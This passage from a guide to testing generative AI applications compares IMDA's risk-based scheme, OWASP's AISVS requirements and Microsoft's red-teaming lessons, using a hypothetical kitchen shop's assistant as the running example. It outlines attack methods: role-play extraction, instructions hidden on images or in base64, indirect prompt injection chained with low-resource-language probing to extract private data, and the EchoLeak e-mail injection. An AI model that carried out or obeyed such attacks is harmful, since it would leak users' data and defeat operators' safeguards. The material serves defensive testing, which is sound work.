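| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether it answers correctly within its subject and declines questions outside it | Document search | Three on facts and law in Singapore and South-East Asia, all in development |
| Bias in decision making | Whether results differ between groups, or change when a tester alters one personal detail | Model, system prompt, input filters | None |
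| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses harmless requests | Filters, system prompt | AILuminate; two for Singapore and South-East Asia in development |
| Data leakage | What it reveals, how easily, and whether it refuses legitimate requests | Filters, system prompt | None |
| Adversarial prompts | Whether direct and indirect attacks succeed | Filters, system prompt | PINT, CyberSecEval 4, BIPIA; AILuminate Jailbreak in development |

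A core benchmark is a public test set that IMDA recommends for a common situation. Only four of the ten core benchmarks were available in January 2026, one of them on request. IMDA recommends none for bias or leakage, because what counts as fair or confidential depends on the application. The kitchen shop would therefore have to write its own tests for leaks of personal data, which are its highest-ranked threat, and for the second-language gap.

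To decide which risks matter, a team lists what people will use the application for and checks each use against the five. In IMDA's example, a medical chatbot for internal use, inaccuracy and bias matter most. Leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less because outsiders can't use the chatbot. EchoLeak is a counterexample to that reasoning, since only employees could question Copilot but anyone could send it instructions by e-mail. It would be safer to ask whose text can reach the prompt than who can use the application. IMDA advises a small test even for risks that seem minor.

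#### Output tests and component tests

An output test checks only what the application produces, while a component test checks a part inside it. IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. If the shop's assistant gives the correct return period after retrieving a page about kettle descaling, the model has probably guessed.

A team can test a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's results change. Switching off one component can mislead when two defences overlap. If the system prompt and the output filter would each stop the same leak, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and the team might conclude that neither is useful. The team therefore also has to test the application with both switched off.

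#### Datasets, metrics and evaluators

IMDA says a test set should match the application's real task, cover both common and rare subjects, and include the different ways people phrase things. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow subject and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but after 50 prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

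IMDA estimates that a team needs roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That estimate is far too low, because at that rate 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

The metric has to fit both the aim of the test and the form of the answer. Exact matching works for multiple-choice questions but would mark "sofa" wrong where the model answer has "couch". For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

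precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a customer asks about a kettle that gives off smoke. The expected answer contains eight claims. The assistant makes five claims, and four of them are among the eight, so its precision is 80% and its completeness is 50%. IMDA notes that precision may matter more in a question-answering application because users can ask again. That reasoning doesn't hold here if the assistant fails to tell her to unplug the kettle.

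An evaluator is whatever compares the answer with the standard. A fixed rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a rule for detecting telephone numbers will miss one written out in words. A language model can judge meaning, but it may score longer answers higher or share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. IMDA therefore wants human experts to check a sample of the automated verdicts, particularly where a mistake could do serious harm.

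Each organisation sets its own pass marks. IMDA recommends a limit of zero for known cases of severe or illegal output. For other output, a team can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and pass the full set, but any single failure on a high-stakes subject still requires an investigation.

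IMDA also allows a team to change a threshold after seeing the results if the team documents its evidence. One accepted reason for lowering a threshold is that another safeguard limits the damage. The team should then have to test that safeguard too, or it could turn a failure into a pass by citing an untested filter.

#### What the trials found

In one trial, the testing company Vulcan tried to extract confidential product details from a manufacturer's internal chatbot, in English and Chinese. Guardrails that passed in English could fail in Chinese. Role-play was the most effective attack. Document search made the answers more relevant but also gave the chatbot more information it could leak, so Vulcan recommended masking sensitive details before indexing the documents.

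Another company, Advai, tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai began with public test sets, including 300 samples from PINT and 100 prompts from BIPIA, then added 386 attacks written by people for this service. The public sets gave a quick first impression, but IMDA concludes that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. A trial of a public health chatbot, with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts, similarly showed that synthetic prompts needed to be combined with realistic user behaviour.

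IMDA's summaries of these three trials give no failure rates, and the companies that ran the trials sell testing. The trials are therefore better evidence of where to look for failures than of how often such applications fail.

In late 2024 IMDA also organised a red-teaming exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries questioned models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use, even when nobody tried to provoke it. Gender bias was the most common kind, largely in answers about women and caregiving. A team that translated an English test set might have missed the stereotypes these experts looked for.

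### By requirement: the AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each one describes something that should be true of a secure system. According to the standard's *Preface*, testers or auditors must be able to verify every requirement objectively, and every requirement must reduce an AI-specific security, privacy or safety risk.

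The right-hand column below matches the chapters with tests in OWASP's guide on the basis of their titles, so the matches are approximate.

| AISVS chapter | Closest tests in the guide |
|---|---|
| 1. Training data integrity and traceability | MOD-03, INF-05 |
| 2. Input validation | APP-01, APP-02 |
| 3. Model lifecycle management and change control | None |
| 4. Infrastructure, configuration and deployment security | INF-02 |
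| 5. Access control and identity | INF-03, in part |
| 6. Supply chain security for models | INF-01 |
| 7. Model behaviour, output control and safety assurance | APP-05, APP-11, APP-12 |
| 8. Memory, embeddings and vector database security | APP-08 |
| 9. Orchestration and agentic security | APP-06, INF-04 |
| 10. Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools) | INF-03 |
| 11. Adversarial robustness | MOD-01 |
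| 12. Monitoring, logging and anomaly detection | None |

Chapters 5 and 12 fill the guide's gaps on logins and logs. On the other hand, no chapter title mentions bias, over-reliance or consent.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production, which would include the shop's assistant.

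The levels don't replace a ranking of threats. OWASP states that the standard is not a risk-management framework. Two shops at Level 2 would have to meet the same requirements, even if one shop's assistant only answered questions and the other's paid refunds.

#### From requirement to test

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." In this identifier, 9 is the chapter, 4 the section and 3 the requirement. OWASP advises including the version, because identifiers may change between releases.

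The kitchen shop's assistant uses a secret key to identify itself to the payment service. If the shop's policy is to replace this key every 30 days, a test could go like this:

1. List every key the assistant uses and find its replacement schedule.
2. Check in the logs that the shop replaced each key on time over the past six months.
3. In a copy of the system, save the current payment key and trigger a replacement.
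4. Send a harmless request with the old key and another with the new one.
5. Ask the assistant for an ordinary refund.

The test passes if no replacement was late, the payment service rejects the old key and accepts the new one, and the refund goes through. An auditor who read the requirement literally could stop after the second step. But without the fourth step, the shop could pass by issuing a new key every month while all the old ones still worked. The wording would also allow one replacement every ten years, so the shop has to justify its interval separately.

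The closest test in the guide is INF-03, which the shop uses to check that customers can't get refunds for other people's orders. The shop could pass either test and fail the other, because INF-03 limits what someone can do with a working key, while C9.4.3 limits how long a stolen key works. A thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for 15 days on average.

Requirements are also useful in purchasing. The shop can't inspect its model supplier's servers, but it can put a list of AISVS identifiers in the contract and request evidence for each one. OWASP's research wiki lists the threats each requirement reduces, the steps for checking it and the limits of the available tools, so the shop can link a supplier's evidence to its own threat model.

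### By impact: Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team thinks the ordinary user's case is probably worse if both get the same harmful content.

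#### Starting from what could happen

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to decide first what harm a failure could cause, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. They consider this more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than starting from a list of attacks. The harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model could help a novelist write or a hospital summarise patients' records, but its mistakes would matter much more in the hospital.

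The system's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often read base64, a way of encoding text, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions in it. Trying this attack on a small model that can't read base64 would waste time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. This makes a model more useful but may also make it more likely to follow malicious ones.

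#### Simple attacks

Some attacks use a model's internal calculations, called gradients, to find the input most likely to make it fail. They need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which commercial products rarely provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the same instructions on top of an image.

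In another exercise, the testers combined several simple steps. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. People wrote all the prompts by hand. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because it depended on the functions and data around the model.

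The report gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same systems, so this finding rests on the team's experience. It also predates OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, covered earlier, which has far outperformed human red-teamers. Simple attacks are still a sensible place to start, but testers who stop there could badly underestimate an attacker with a good tool.

Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than it gains, since they don't expect anyone to make these systems completely secure. For the kitchen shop, a €100 limit on each refund seems to make two days of skilled work unprofitable. But an attacker can reuse a working method on many orders, so the shop also needs a daily cap on total refunds.

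#### Automation and the limits of benchmarks

Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that rewrites and encodes prompts, runs attacks over several turns and scores the replies. It lets the team try many more attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the risks, design attacks on the whole system and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine. They also had people play users in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, to see how it responded to grief or thoughts of self-harm.

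They accept that benchmarks are good for comparing models on the same data. However, a benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already defined, and it may not reflect the setting in which people use a product very well. To explore a newer harm, the team connected a language model to speech software and prompted it to persuade people to fall for a scam. This showed that such a system could work, but not how many people it would fool.

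The team also tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. After basic training, the model had received safety training only in English, but its refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. In Vulcan's trial, however, an application's guardrails failed in Chinese. Different models or filters could explain the difference, so a developer's results for a model in one language are weak evidence of how an application will behave in another.

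Two good red teams may find different problems in an open-ended search, and neither can say what share of the possible problems it has covered. If the shop replaced its model, it could rerun a test set like IMDA's and compare the scores, but a second red-team exercise might produce different results simply because different people took part.

### One leak under four schemes

Suppose a stranger wants to use the kitchen shop's assistant to find out where a former customer lives. Her details are in an old support ticket because the removal script missed them.

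Under the four pillars, the shop chose DAT-02, its test with 50 made-up customers. If the removal script fails on one ticket in 1,000, about 200 of the shop's 200,000 tickets still identify somebody. But the script would clean all 50 test tickets about 95% of the time, so the shop would probably pass the test.

Under IMDA's scheme, the tester would focus on how easily the assistant reveals the planted details. She could ask for an address outright, provide the start of a ticket for the assistant to complete, or show it examples of earlier leaks. She would also count the times it tried to help but gave a wrong address, because next time it might give the right one. She would include legitimate requests too, such as customers asking about their own orders.

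The component test would reveal more because the shop could search the text of the index for every name and address in its customer database, covering all 200,000 tickets instead of a sample. IMDA leaves caches and storage to other security checks, so a leak from a backup could go unnoticed.

A team using AISVS would start with the chapters on access control, vector databases and logs. Correct permissions wouldn't prevent this leak, because the shop intends every customer's questions to search the same tickets. The team might have more success testing for the risk of a stolen backup. OWASP's AI Exchange recommends that a tester with direct read access to the vector store try to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings. If the tester succeeds, anyone who copies the database may be able to read the tickets without using the assistant.

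Microsoft's team would start with what a stalker might do to the customer. One tester might notice a ticket with no name or address that mentions a fire in the only bakery in a small village. A neighbour could identify the customer from the ticket, but neither the database comparison nor the made-up customers would reveal the problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe an attack in which researchers reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the transmitted tokens. No test of the model's behaviour would have found the fault, because it was in the transmission.

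| Scheme | What the shop would test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four pillars | Whether details of made-up customers appear in the index or in answers | Rare failures of the removal script; customers who can be recognised without a name |
| Risk (IMDA) | Which kinds of prompt extract details, how often, and whether legitimate requests still work | Leaks through storage, caches or the network |
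| Requirement (AISVS) | Access rights, protection of the vector store, and logs | Personal details in tickets that everyone has permission to search |
| Impact (Microsoft) | Any route by which a stranger could identify or find a customer | How often each route works; routes that no tester imagines |

For this threat, the shop should begin with the harm and spend an afternoon reading real tickets, because made-up tickets contain only the details their author thought of. It can then use the database comparison to measure the leakage rate and the relevant AISVS requirements to check the storage. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will output any private information in its input if that input also includes untrusted text. The shop's best remedy is therefore to stop indexing raw tickets, whatever the leakage rate.

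### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

For some systems, European law will require several of these kinds of evidence. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. The kitchen shop's support assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a hiring tool in one of its European offices would be. The vendor, as the tool's provider, would have most of the testing duties.

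| Article | Main duties | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse; test before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Responsible AI, security |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine the data for bias and gaps | Responsible AI, MLOps |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently throughout the system's life; state its accuracy in the instructions; resist attacks such as data poisoning and evasion | MLOps, security |

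None of the schemes is enough for all three articles. A vendor could use Microsoft's approach to find the foreseeable harms that Article 9 covers, and IMDA's to set metrics and thresholds for them. AISVS would help with the security part of Article 15, but the vendor would need other tests for the bias examination in Article 10. The vendor would also have to keep measuring accuracy after release, whereas IMDA's kit deals mainly with tests before release.

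The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Until December 2027, a European employer that wants this evidence from a vendor will mostly have to ask for it in the contract.

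Like New York's Local Law 144, the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. But Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. If a vendor's tool had a very low ratio for one group, publishing the figure would not be enough to meet that duty. The vendor would have to improve the tool or justify the remaining difference, and record the threshold it had set before the test.
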